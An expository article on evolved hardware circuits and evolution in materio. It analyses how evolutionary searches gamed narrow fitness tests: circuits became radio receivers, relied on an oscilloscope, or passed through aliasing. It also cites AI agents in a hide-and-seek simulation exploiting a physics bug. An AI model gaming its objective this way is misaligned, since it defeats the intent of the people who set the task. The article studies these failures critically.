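Thompson's circuit degraded much more gently, but the two sets of tests are hard to compare. Thompson heated his chip to only 43 °C, and his detailed figures for moving the circuit come from a single chip. Whitley and colleagues tried one evolved oscillator, whose output was already unstable, on three other chips. They describe their results as just enough to confirm that evolved circuits still depend on the chip and its surroundings. The results don't show how often a circuit would still work after being moved to another chip.

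### The tone discriminator on a modern chip

Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan of Leipzig University repeated Thompson's best-known experiment on a modern chip, the iCE40 (*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, 2022). They worked out how to represent the cells of Thompson's chip, the Xilinx XC6216, on the iCE40 and evolved a new circuit that tells two tones apart. Thompson's success therefore did not depend on some peculiarity of the XC6216. Because the new circuit evolved separately and on different silicon, it may record the length of a pulse in a different way from Thompson's.

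Loading time was a major obstacle. Whitley and colleagues reported that their set-up took 3.5 seconds to load each configuration. At that rate, loading 250,000 configurations would take ten days, not counting testing. The Leipzig group achieved more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches, partly by sending each configuration straight to the FPGA instead of first writing it to a separate flash memory chip. A speed-up of that size would cut the ten days to about two hours.

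*Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022), by the same group, also describes how to make the files smaller. An iCE40 sets its whole configuration memory to zero before it loads a new design, so the file can leave out rows that contain only zeros. This and a few similar changes reduced the file for one evolved design from 135 to 27 kilobytes. The group estimates that smaller files can save more than 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 reconfigurations.

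Experiments of this kind are now fairly cheap to set up. *BitstreamEvolution*, free software for evolving iCE40 configurations, needs little more than a Linux computer, an iCE40 board and an Arduino, a hobbyist microcontroller board. It can score circuits by how many pulses they produce, how much their voltage varies, or both. Whitley's doctoral dissertation at Indiana University, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024), is also on this subject.

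Other researchers are trying to avoid a separate search for every circuit. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) presents a neural network that learns to configure and repair many different circuits. Once trained, it corrected more than 99.99% of errors in the circuits' settings, even when the damage was up to five times as extensive as anything in its training. The paper's objection to evolutionary search is that it has to be run in full again for each new circuit. If an evolved circuit works properly on only one chip, a manufacturer might have to repeat the search for every copy. Thompson's seven-hour recovery suggests that adapting an existing population can be much faster than starting again, but he showed this only for a move within one chip.

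## How did circuits evolved to oscillate become radio receivers?

The tone discriminator was hard to analyse partly because a probe can't reach the cells inside an FPGA. Paul Layzell therefore built a board on which he could measure every connection between components. He and Jon Bird used this board to evolve the circuits they described in 2002, some of which apparently picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

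### The Evolvable Motherboard

*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a triangular grid of wires with electronic switches that can join any wire to any other. Transistors or other parts sit on up to six plug-in boards, each connected to up to eight wires. The grid has about 1,500 switches, which allow roughly 10⁴²⁰ different circuits. A computer can set up a new circuit in less than a millisecond.

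The switches are analogue semiconductor switches with no moving contacts. A closed switch behaves like a resistor of at least 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. Layzell relied on this resistance to protect the board. Any short circuit across the power supply has to pass through at least two switches, or at least 100 ohms, which limits the current from a 2.5-volt supply to 25 milliamps. A switch can survive that current, so the algorithm could try random circuits without burning out the grid.

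In Layzell's first experiment, the switches were meant to serve as wiring, but their resistance became part of the design. He started the search with a poor NOT gate, a circuit whose output should be high when its input is low, and vice versa. Over 470 generations, the best score rose from 32,000 to 97,000 out of a possible 140,000, although the circuit still consisted of one transistor connected in the same basic way. Most of the gain came from extra connections between the transistor and the 0-volt line. Each switch added alongside the others lowered their combined resistance, which improved the connection.

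### Ten transistors and no capacitor

In a conventional oscillator, a capacitor discharging through a resistor sets the frequency, and lower frequencies need a larger capacitor or resistor. Large capacitors are hard to make on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them as separate parts, which adds cost. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator with a precise frequency of 25 kHz and no capacitors. Results from the tone discriminator had suggested that parasitic effects could do the timing.

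Layzell gave the algorithm ten bipolar transistors, a common type of amplifying component. This made the task harder than it would have been on an FPGA, because a loop of logic gates is likely to oscillate, while a network of transistors does so only if its voltages and currents fall within narrow limits. In preliminary runs, he rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation. Random circuits were extremely unlikely to produce one, so the algorithm had no better circuits to select.

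Layzell therefore rewarded any output signal, even noise. This was a sensible intermediate goal because an oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds part of its output back to its input. A circuit that amplifies noise already has at least one transistor working within the right limits, and a few more mutations might add the feedback.

### What the score rewarded

Layzell measured the frequency with a converter that turned the circuit's output frequency into a voltage. The converter responded to signals stronger than 10 millivolts and produced 0 to 6 volts in proportion to the frequency, with 3 volts for the 25 kHz target. For each test, the equipment set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle, and then took 20 samples 100 microseconds apart. Sampling therefore lasted 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

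Reconstructed from the terms that Bird and Layzell define, the fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a if f is 60 Hz or below

The first term, a, is the average amplitude, or strength, of the output, and it counts whether or not the signal repeats regularly. The average frequency is f. The last bracket equals 25,000 when f is at the 25 kHz target and falls by 1 for every hertz of error in either direction, so 20 kHz and 30 kHz both give 20,000.

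The ratio f_min / f_max is the lowest of the 20 frequency samples divided by the highest. It equals 1 for a constant frequency and 0.8 for one that varies between 20 and 25 kHz. The converter maps 25,000 Hz to 3 volts, so its constant k is 0.00012 volts per hertz, and the frequency term is at most 3.

Circuits readily pick up hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz. Layzell set the 60 Hz limit to avoid giving circuits credit for this frequency.

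Bird and Layzell don't state the unit of a, but if it was volts, a signal of 10 millivolts was worth only 0.01. That small reward still mattered, because below 10 millivolts the converter registered no frequency. Selection for amplitude could raise a circuit's output to that threshold, and beyond it up to 3 more points became available. A circuit could earn most of them without oscillating. For example, a 30-millivolt signal from outside that averaged 24 kHz and wandered between 23 and 25 kHz would score

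0.03 + 0.92 × 2.88 = 2.68

while a perfect 25 kHz oscillator with an output of 100 millivolts would score 3.10. No term in the formula depended on where the signal came from.

### Oscillators and receivers

Layzell ran the search 20 times. Ten runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts.

Layzell and Bird found it difficult to work out how these oscillators kept time. They examined a typical one with an oscilloscope and ruled out beat frequencies. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real circuit failed to oscillate. When they replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, or 7.5 kHz at the target frequency. Layzell had noted earlier that the current gain of one common model, the BC109, ranges from 200 to 800 between individual transistors.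 The switches almost certainly contributed too, but although the board was built for analysis, he could probe only their connections and not the circuitry inside them.

Other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. An oscilloscope showed that their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. They don't say how many circuits did this.

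Later accounts simplify the result. Bird and Layzell mention "some circuits" with high fitness, but Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that "cheated" by becoming a radio. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, also describes one circuit and calls its score near-perfect. The difference matters because Bird and Layzell's formula scored a real oscillator higher than a receiver. A receiver was an easier way to get a good score, and a search that found one could get stuck there.

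A longer test would have lowered the receivers' scores if it had captured more of the fluctuation. But it would not by itself have stopped a circuit from relaying a steady outside signal. A circuit with irregular output can also pass a long test that measures the wrong thing, as the iCE40 pulse oscillator did with its one-second count.

### A circuit-board track as an aerial

A radio receiver needs an aerial, a conductor in which passing radio waves produce a small voltage. It also needs a high input impedance, meaning that its input draws very little current. Suppose a short piece of metal acts as a weak voltage source with an internal impedance of 10 megohms. Only about five millionths of its voltage would reach a circuit with an input impedance of 50 ohms, compared with about 91% for one with an input impedance of 100 megohms.

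Bird and Layzell explain that the board's printed copper tracks, which normally carry signals between components, served as the aerial. The tracks led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 megohms. This switch formed part of the input, although an engineer would treat an open switch as no connection.

Some direct evidence of the high impedance came from circuits that did not oscillate. In many of them, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close to the board, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed. An electrometer, which measures electric charge while drawing almost no current, behaves the same way.

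The hand test confirms that the circuits could respond to very weak electrical influences, but it does not identify the source of the 25 kHz signal. Bird and Layzell don't report switching off the computers or shielding the board, nor do they say which part of a computer emitted the signal. Their explanation fits the weak, fluctuating output and the sensitive input, and they present it cautiously.

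A passage quoted in Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) is more definite. It says the researchers identified a long track as the antenna "after exhaustive testing", and quotes Bird as saying that one sudden mutation probably made reception possible. Such a mutation is plausible because a single switch on the board can connect a long track to an amplifier, but nobody seems to have identified it.

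### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and a faulty wire

Layzell had already found a circuit that depended on laboratory equipment. His second NOT gate experiment started from random strings and ran for about 2,000 generations without success before a working gate appeared and improved rapidly. The gate behaved almost perfectly on the oscilloscope, although the algorithm had not connected the circuit to the 0-volt line. It should not have worked, because current needs a path from the supply to 0 volts.

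The missing path ran through the oscilloscope. An oscilloscope draws a tiny current from whatever it measures, and this one acted as a 10-megohm resistor between the output and 0 volts. With a 2.8-volt supply, at most 0.28 microamps could flow through it, which was enough for the gate to work. The gate stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation.

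This gate was otherwise robust. Layzell swapped the board holding its transistors for others and got almost identical scores. Adding one resistor would probably have made the circuit usable.

Some of the oscillators also stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. This dependence was harder to interpret because the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, so only a very small disturbance could have reached the circuit.

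The circuit did not need the soldering iron. When Bird and Layzell loaded it again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off. But it failed to start if the computer set the switches in a different order from the original, even though the finished connections were the same. They suggest that the circuit depended on an initial condition, such as a charge left somewhere on the board, that arose only when the switches closed in a particular order. A circuit that can either oscillate or stay silent would behave like this, because the right order starts the oscillation and a small jolt from the power supply can end it.

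The fitness test was unlikely to reveal this weakness because it lasted only a few milliseconds. If the computer always set the switches in the same order, every test also began the same way.

Jason Lohn, who led the Evolvable Systems Group at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon that researchers sometimes powered an experiment through a faulty wire by mistake. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits, which had evolved with the fault present.

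### The right readings from the wrong frequency

A circuit can also generate its own signal and still get a good score at the wrong frequency. In *Evolving oscillators in silico*, Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous (1999) evolved oscillators on FPGAs at Bell Labs. The circuits closely matched the target frequencies on the test, but they were oscillating at a harmonic, or whole-number multiple, of the target. The mismatch went undetected because of aliasing, an error that occurs when an instrument takes readings too seldom to follow a fast signal.

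Suppose the target is a 1 kHz square wave, high for the first half of each cycle and low for the second, and the instrument reads the voltage 4,000 times a second, or once every 250 microseconds. Between readings, a 1 kHz wave completes a quarter of a cycle, while a 5 kHz wave completes one and a quarter. The instrument can't detect the extra whole cycle. If both waves are a tenth of the way through a cycle at the first reading, both produce the same repeating sequence of readings: high, high, low, low.

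| Reading | Cycles completed at 1 kHz | Cycles completed at 5 kHz | Voltage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | high |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.35 | high |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.60 | low |
| 4 | 0.85 | 3.85 | low |

The pattern then repeats, so the two waves are indistinguishable. The same is true of 9 kHz, 13 kHz and so on in steps of 4 kHz. Fast oscillations are much easier to produce than slow ones on an FPGA, whose gates switch within nanoseconds. A test with this flaw lets the search succeed with any of a long series of fast frequencies, because they all count as the slow target.

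Aliasing can also make an oscillator appear far less stable than it is. A circuit running at 1,001 kHz would pass the test in this example. If a temperature change raised its frequency by 0.1%, to about 1,002 kHz, the readings would show 2 kHz, twice the target. The same percentage drift would put a true 1 kHz oscillator off by only 1 Hz. *Evolving oscillators in silico* reports that the frequencies of the Bell Labs circuits were sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip. Aliasing may have magnified these effects in the test, though unclocked circuits are often sensitive to both without it. The Bell Labs group also found that running the chip below its specified voltage often produced more and better solutions.

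Layzell's equipment avoided this error. His converter turned the signal's frequency into a voltage before the computer took any readings, so a 5 kHz signal produced 0.6 volts and a 1 kHz signal produced 0.12 volts, however rarely the computer checked. This may be why Bird and Layzell could describe his ten successes, three years after the Bell Labs paper, as the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies. But the converter responded in the same way to a radio signal the circuit had picked up as to an oscillation the circuit had generated.

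### Could a simulation have produced the radio?

Bird and Layzell were mainly interested in the radio as an example of how new senses evolve. They compared it with the mammalian ear, which contains a bone that began as part of the gill apparatus in fish and later helped support the jaw. On Layzell's board, copper tracks meant as wiring worked as an aerial. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensors in a comparable way, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

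Bird and Layzell argue that simulating this process is practically impossible. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects a sensor and leave out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the calculation manageable. The program therefore fixes in advance every way the surroundings can affect the design, and the search can only choose among them. Bird and Layzell consider a sensor new only if the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which disturbances are useful.

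This is convincing for the radio itself, because an ordinary circuit simulation leaves out the radio emissions of nearby PCs and the copper tracks' ability to receive them. Layzell's simulation could not reproduce his real oscillators.

But a programmer who writes all the rules may not foresee every interaction they allow. Dharna and colleagues state that cheating by radio was possible only because the circuit evolved in a physical medium, yet their collection also contains unplanned interactions in software. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek by Baker and colleagues, players learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to their opponents' shelter. The simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and its designers had not expected anyone to use this to move a box. Lehman and colleagues describe another case that involves no new sensor. Evolved software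 had too few rules to perform its task correctly, but it succeeded by exploiting the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

*Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* (2021) gives a more specific reason why new sensors rarely appear in simulations. Simulated objects usually obey only one set of laws, such as those of mechanics, whereas physical objects have mechanical, electrical and chemical properties at the same time. A copper track conducts current but also responds to radio waves, so evolution can use it to connect a circuit to its surroundings. Evolution can't use a simulated wire this way if the simulation models only conduction.

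If this is the obstacle, a richer simulation could overcome it. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) proposes components with properties in several domains. For instance, a component that an organism first uses to move might also be sensitive to light. It could later evolve into a simple eye, although nobody had programmed one. *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2003) had the same aim and suggested a model with a less rigid boundary between an organism and its environment.

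Bird and Layzell could reply that whoever made the component sensitive to light had already specified the interaction. That reply is less convincing for a simulation built from general physical laws. A programmer could enter the equations of electromagnetism, the shape of every copper track and a computer that emits radio waves, without considering that a track might act as an aerial. If a receiver then evolved, it would be using a disturbance that the programmer had not intended as an input, which is close to Bird and Layzell's own definition of a new sensor.

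The remaining obstacles to simulating the circuit are practical. A detailed electromagnetic calculation would take far longer than a real test, which took less than 10 milliseconds on Layzell's board. Somebody would also have to think of including the computer in the model. The NOT gate illustrates this second difficulty. A simulation reproduced its behavior once the model included the oscilloscope, but Layzell learned that the oscilloscope was part of the circuit by unplugging the real one.

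## Can evolution compute with a material nobody has modelled?

A copper track that acts as an aerial is a nuisance to an engineer who wants a reliable product, but some researchers saw an opportunity in such accidents. If evolution can use physics that no circuit diagram shows, a suitable piece of material might replace the chip. In evolution in materio, an evolutionary algorithm searches for input signals that make an unmodelled material perform a computation. The experimenter applies voltages at some points and measures voltages at others, without needing a theory of what happens in between.

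### Gordon Pask's ear

The electrochemical ear that Bird and Layzell compared with their radio is about forty years older than evolvable hardware. Gordon Pask, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, grew it in London with his friend Stafford Beer. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe the apparatus as a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes and a limited supply of current. Threads of iron form between the electrodes, mostly where the current is strongest, and compete for the limited supply. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it draws more current, while a thread that carries none dissolves.

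The network had a simple kind of memory. When Pask changed the currents, a new network slowly replaced the old one. When he restored the original currents, the old network tended to grow back, and did so faster if it had existed for a long time.

One night in 1956 or 1957, by Beer's recollection, the two men tried to make the threads respond to sound. They lowered a microphone from a window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, and rewarded any response with more current. Thread structures are slightly sensitive to vibration, so a part that happened to respond in the right way received more current and grew, even though the reward did not specify what should grow.

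In *The Natural History of Networks*, Pask (1960) reports that the ear learned to distinguish about 50 cycles per second from about 100 after roughly half a day of training. He describes the ear as a gap in the thread structure containing fibrils that resonated with the sound. When asked about it at a conference in 1959, he said he could offer nothing more detailed than this "qualitative assertion".

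This evidence is weak. Beer could not remember exactly how they had delivered the reward, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. The lower frequency also matches the mains hum that Layzell excluded from his scoring, and the higher one matches the 100 Hz ripple that a simple rectifier on the same supply leaves in its direct current. A cell with a mains-powered supply could in principle respond to either without detecting sound, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to rule this out.

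### A display on a circuit board

Julian Miller and Keith Downing coined the term "evolution in materio" in 2002. According to *Evolution in Materio*, by Harding, Miller and Rietman, Miller and Downing took Thompson's tone discriminator as a sign that evolution could exploit many materials besides silicon, and they suggested liquid crystal. Its rod-shaped molecules move around as in a liquid but tend to point the same way, and a voltage can turn them. An ordinary liquid-crystal display already has hundreds of electrodes.

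In a longer paper with almost the same title, Harding and colleagues explain how Simon Harding and Miller tested the idea. They took the glass out of a display and laid it over the contact pads of a circuit board. The fit was rough, and many pads touched more than one of the display's connections. They knew neither the display's internal layout nor its electrical characteristics. A 4.7-kilohm resistor at each contact protected the thin wires inside the display.

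Their version of Thompson's tone task used frequencies of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. A single test ran as follows:

1. The computer reads a candidate design, which consists of 64 whole numbers from 0 to 8 and five voltages. Each whole number assigns one contact to one of eight lines or leaves it unconnected. The lines are ground, the incoming tone, the recorder and the five voltages.
2. Electronic switches make these connections. The five voltages, each between −10 and +10 volts, stay constant throughout the test.
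3. The incoming line carries a square wave between 0 and 5 volts, in bursts of 250 milliseconds with no gaps between them.
4. The recorder samples the output. A sample above 0.1 volts counts as high and one below 0.1 volts as low.
5. The computer works out the share of samples in the correct state:

fitness = (low samples during 100 Hz + high samples during 5 kHz) / (all samples)

The formula printed in the paper swaps the two tones. If the recorder takes 500 samples of each tone, and 400 of the first and 450 of the second are correct, the score is 0.85. A dead circuit that always outputs 0 volts scores 0.5.

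There are about 10⁸⁵ possible designs, including those the program excludes because they might damage the display. The algorithm kept 40 candidates and varied them by mutation alone. Each generation took about a minute, and each run stopped after 100 generations.

Harding and Miller found the task easier to evolve in liquid crystal than on an FPGA. Mohid's University of York doctoral thesis, *Evolution-In-Materio* (2015), gives the success rate as 10% of runs. Both can be true because Thompson needed about 4,100 generations to get a clean answer on the FPGA. But Harding and Miller used tones that differed in frequency by a factor of 50, compared with Thompson's 10, and their best circuits gave the correct output only most of the time.

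They also used the display to steer a simulated robot. Two distance sensors each produced a square wave, from 1 Hz for a near obstacle to 5,000 Hz for a distant one, and two output voltages switched the motors on and off. Mohid reports success in 36% of runs, after an average of 62 generations. When Harding and Miller put the evolved controllers into a second environment, 35% of them could explore it. The display also evolved to act as various logic gates, within 40 generations on average, although it was slow and sometimes failed.

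### Loading the same design again

A successful tone discriminator stopped working when Harding and Miller reloaded its settings, but the behaviour returned after two or three more generations of evolution. Harding later tested this more systematically with the robot controllers, loading the same settings ten times in a row and then repeating the test with other settings loaded in between. Mohid reports that the scores fell in both cases. Settings that fail when reloaded into their own display are unlikely to work in another one.

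Harding and colleagues could not say whether the liquid crystal or some other component caused the instability. One plausible explanation is that the material's state depends on its history, because voltages from earlier candidates may leave molecules or stray charges in positions that the next candidate relies on. In that case the settings are only part of the design, as they were for Layzell's oscillator that started only when the switches closed in a particular order.

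Massey, Pearson and colleagues at Durham University made use of such changes by suspending carbon nanotubes, which are tiny conducting cylinders, in liquid crystal so that voltages could rearrange them. Under an electron microscope, samples that had received voltages looked different from a control sample that had not. Massey and colleagues conclude that training reorganized the material in a way that helped it sort data into classes. Vissol-Gaudin's *Evolutionary computation based on nanocomposite training* (2020) treats the problem as a search over both the voltages and the changing state of the material.

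### Nanotubes, gold particles and dopant atoms

Another option is to fix the nanotubes in place. Kotsialos, Massey and colleagues (2014) dispersed them at random in a solid polymer film and trained it to perform logical functions, including a full adder, which adds three binary digits. Mohid summarizes work by Clegg and colleagues, from the same European project, on the harder problem of classifying two standard sets of data. One nanotube film correctly classified about 69% of the flowers in the Iris data. The data contain three species in equal numbers, so guessing would give 33%, while a simple statistical method on a computer gets well over 90%. On a set of genuine and forged banknotes, the same film reached about 73% and a different film reached about 95%.

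Bose, Lawrence and colleagues at the University of Twente worked at a much smaller scale in *Evolution of a Designless Nanoparticle Network into Reconfigurable Boolean Logic* (2015). They put gold particles about 20 nanometres across inside a ring of electrodes. Two electrodes carried the inputs, one delivered the output current, and a genetic algorithm set the voltages on the rest. A particle this small can block current because one extra electron on it repels the next. Changing the nearby voltages removes the block, so each particle acts as a switch. The effect is strong only within a few degrees of absolute zero, because heat pushes electrons past the block at higher temperatures.

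Two binary inputs have four combinations, each of which can give a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible logical functions. According to R&D World, a single network could perform all 16, and evolution took less than an hour. Bose and colleagues estimate that a conventional circuit with this flexibility would need about ten transistors. The University of Twente's *Darwin on a Chip* calls the result a proof of principle.

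Chen, van Gelder and colleagues (2020), also at Twente, removed the need for extreme cold. In *Classification with a Disordered Dopant-Atom Network in Silicon*, they used boron atoms scattered through silicon. Charge hops from one atom to the next, and surrounding voltages change how easily it hops. The device performed all the logic gates at up to room temperature. The team then evolved filters that each responded to particular patterns in a square of four pixels, and used them on images of handwritten digits.

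### What is doing the computing?

Each of these experiments also contains switches, a measuring instrument and a search algorithm, any of which might be performing the computation that the experimenter credits to the material.

Harding and colleagues considered the switches on their board and judged them unlikely to matter. They assumed that the tone discriminator was a network of resistances and capacitances inside the display, which would treat slow and fast signals differently. The switches have capacitance as well, but only about 20 picofarads. Combined with the 4.7-kilohm resistor at a contact, it gives a time constant of

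τ = R × C = 4,700 × 20 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.1 microseconds

Even the 5 kHz tone stays high for 100 microseconds at a time, so a filter this fast would treat both tones alike.

This reasoning applies only to current that flows through the resistors. The algorithm could also leave a contact unconnected, and an open switch on Layzell's board had an impedance of at least 100 megohms. At 100 megohms, 20 picofarads give a time constant of 2 milliseconds. The fast tone stays high for 0.1 milliseconds and the slow one for 5, so a filter with this time constant would respond to them very differently, even without any liquid crystal. The obvious control is to remove the display and run the search again. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that proving the liquid crystal was responsible would take more work.

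Clegg's banknote results come closer to a controlled comparison, because both films ran on the same equipment. The rise from 73% to 95% suggests that the film affected the outcome. It does not show that the film did the classifying, since a poorly conducting film could have weakened the signals the rest of the equipment needed.

The read-out can also contribute more to the computation than it appears to. Kotsialos and colleagues converted the film's output voltage into a 0 or a 1 by comparing it with one or more thresholds, and Mohid lists how many they used for each function. Suppose the film were only a network of ordinary resistors whose output rose by the same amount for each input that was on.

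| Function | Inputs on when the answer is 1 | Thresholds needed with plain resistors | Thresholds used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 or 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | exactly 1 of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full adder, carry digit | 2 or 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Full adder, sum digit | 1 or 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns match in every row. The film may have behaved in more complicated ways, but that isn't needed to explain these results. A few resistors with the same thresholds could have performed all five functions.

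XOR with a single threshold is a much better test. The output of a resistor network with two inputs A and B is

V = aA + bB + c

where a, b and c are constants. For XOR, V has to exceed the threshold t when exactly one input is on, so a + c > t and b + c > t. Adding these gives a + b + 2c > 2t. V also has to stay below t when both inputs are off or both are on, so c < t and a + b + c < t, which add up to a + b + 2c < 2t. Both results can't be true. Any device that performs XOR on steady voltages with one threshold must therefore contain something that does not simply add.

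Harding and Miller's display partly passed this test. They used a single threshold of 0.1 volts, and XOR was the hardest gate to evolve. They tested each of the four input combinations three times and accepted a score of 10 out of 12, so some accepted gates still made mistakes. We also can't tell from a success whether the non-additive part was in the liquid crystal, at its electrodes or in the switches.

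The gold network is more convincing because known physics predicts the behaviour it depends on. Its particles should block and release current near absolute zero and lose this ability as they warm up. Warming only the network would be a good control, because the electronics outside the refrigerator would stay the same. Even so, Wilfred van der Wiel, one of the Twente researchers, told New Atlas that the team understood the general physics but not the paths the current took.

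There is good evidence that an evolutionary algorithm is not essential for finding logic gates. Lykkebø and colleagues, whose work Mohid also describes, applied one of two voltages to each of nine control electrodes on a nanotube film. With the inputs and output in fixed places, that allows only 2⁹ = 512 settings. They tried all of them and found AND, OR, NAND, NOR and XOR. The film and its equipment could already perform these functions, so any method of searching through the settings would have found them.

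The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a more doubtful example. Clegg and colleagues read one voltage per city from a nanotube film and visited the cities in order of voltage. The algorithm then adjusted the control voltages to shorten the trip. A run could test 6,000 new candidates, four in each of 1,500 generations, and nine cities have only 20,160 different round trips. The film supplied candidate routes, but the algorithm compared their lengths and chose between them. A program that shuffled the cities at random might have worked as well, and could be run as a simple control. The run produced a route for those nine cities, not a device that could plan routes for others.

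*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) rejects any claim that evolution in materio can solve hard problems of this kind exactly, because the method involves no algorithmic procedure apart from the search run outside the material. It adds that most demonstrations have involved small problems or simple functions such as logic gates.

In a fairer test, researchers freeze the settings after training and give the device new inputs, so the search can't help any more. They can also run the same software with and without the material. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with their handwritten digits. A simple classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, did substantially better on the outputs of the dopant filters than on the original pixels, so the filters had contributed something the classifier could not do by itself.

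### Training on the real device

Evolution uses only each candidate's score. Most neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of adjustable units, learn faster because their training method calculates how a small change to each setting would alter the error. A physical neural network replaces some of these layers with a real object, so the calculation needs equations for an object that nobody has modelled exactly.

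Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022) offered a compromise in *Deep Physical Neural Networks Trained with Backpropagation*. They send each input through the real device to measure the actual error, and use an approximate model only to decide which way to change the settings. A device with one setting, w, shows why this helps. Its output should be 10. The model predicts 2w, but the device produces 2.4w.

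| Step | Setting w | Measured output | Error | Correction (error ÷ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 12.00 | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 9.60 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 4.20 | 10.08 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 4.16 | 9.98 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Training entirely in the model would have stopped at w = 5, where the real output is 20% too high. Training with measurements from the device still reaches the right answer, because the inaccurate model gives the correct direction for each change. Wright and colleagues applied the method to an optical system, an electronic circuit and a vibrating metal plate. Their optical system recognized spoken vowels with 93% accuracy, compared with about 40% when they trained it only in simulation.

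In *Gradient Descent in Materio*, Boon, Ruiz Euler and colleagues (2021) use no model of their dopant network. They add a tiny oscillation to each control voltage, each at its own frequency, and measure how strongly each frequency appears in the output. These measurements simultaneously show how sensitive the output is to each voltage.

All these methods handle differences between devices by finding separate settings for each one. That works around manufacturing variation, as Bose and colleagues pointed out for their gold network, but it has the same drawback as evolving a circuit separately for every chip. Drift is harder to handle because training on the real device corrects only for its condition at the time. If the device in the table changed after training so that it produced 2.6w, its output would rise from 10 to about 10.8, and the error would remain until somebody measured it and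 retrained the device. A device that changes from hour to hour needs repeated correction.

In 2025 the Twente work returned to sound with *Analogue Speech Recognition Based on Physical Computing*, by Zolfagharinejad, Büchel and colleagues. They used dopant networks at room temperature to extract features from raw audio, much as the inner ear does. A second analogue chip, with a conventional neural network stored in its memory cells, then identified the words. The system came close to the accuracy of software on two standard collections of spoken words, but that result depends on both chips, since the dopant networks only extracted the features. In the same year, *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, a review of the wider field by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, described physical neural networks as still confined to small laboratory demonstrations. No method of training them had yet matched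 the standard one on large models.

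## Why do circuits that pass in simulation fail in hardware?

Chip manufacturers can rarely afford to build and measure every candidate design. McConaghy and Gielen (2005), in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, put the cost of the masks, the templates for a chip's layers, at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Engineers therefore settle most of a design in simulation. A simulated circuit can't come to depend on a soldering iron or a nearby PC, but it may still fail when built.

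Circuits that pass in simulation fail in hardware mainly because the simulator calculates their behaviour wrongly or because the test leaves out something they will meet in use. Running a wider test in the same simulator can help to distinguish the two. If the circuit now fails, the original test was too narrow. If it still passes but the chip doesn't work, an error in the simulator is the more likely cause.

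### What SPICE calculates

Most analogue circuit simulation uses SPICE, a family of programs that began at the University of California, Berkeley. The user supplies a netlist, which lists the components and the points, or nodes, where they connect. SPICE then looks for voltages at which the total current flowing into each node equals the total current flowing out.

Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, uses a very small example. Two 1,000-ohm resistors connect a 5-volt supply to ground, one after the other. If V is the voltage at the node between them, the currents balance when

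(5 − V) / 1000 = V / 1000

so V is 2.5 volts. Capacitors add time to the equations, which SPICE handles by advancing in small steps. For transistors it relies on a model, a set of formulas that give the current for any combination of voltages. McConaghy and Gielen note that these models typically need hundreds of parameters.

SPICE treats the netlist as a complete description of the circuit. Wires conduct perfectly, and neighbouring wires don't affect each other unless the netlist includes a capacitor between them. An ideal supply delivers any current the circuit draws, and no transistor burns out. When Hedayati Pirouzan left the far end of the second resistor unconnected, no current could flow and the middle node rose to 5 volts. The open-source program ngspice reported this voltage without a warning. It was correct for that netlist but not for the circuit he wanted. In a set of 150 circuits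 generated by an AI model, he found 16 that ran in ngspice without a warning but failed a structural check, most of them because of one loose terminal.

### Gates that passed a narrow test

In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) describe several evolved logic gates that passed their tests and later proved faulty. In each case, a more thorough test revealed the fault.

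One circuit was an OR gate, which should output 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1. The test during evolution included all four input combinations, but in only one order.

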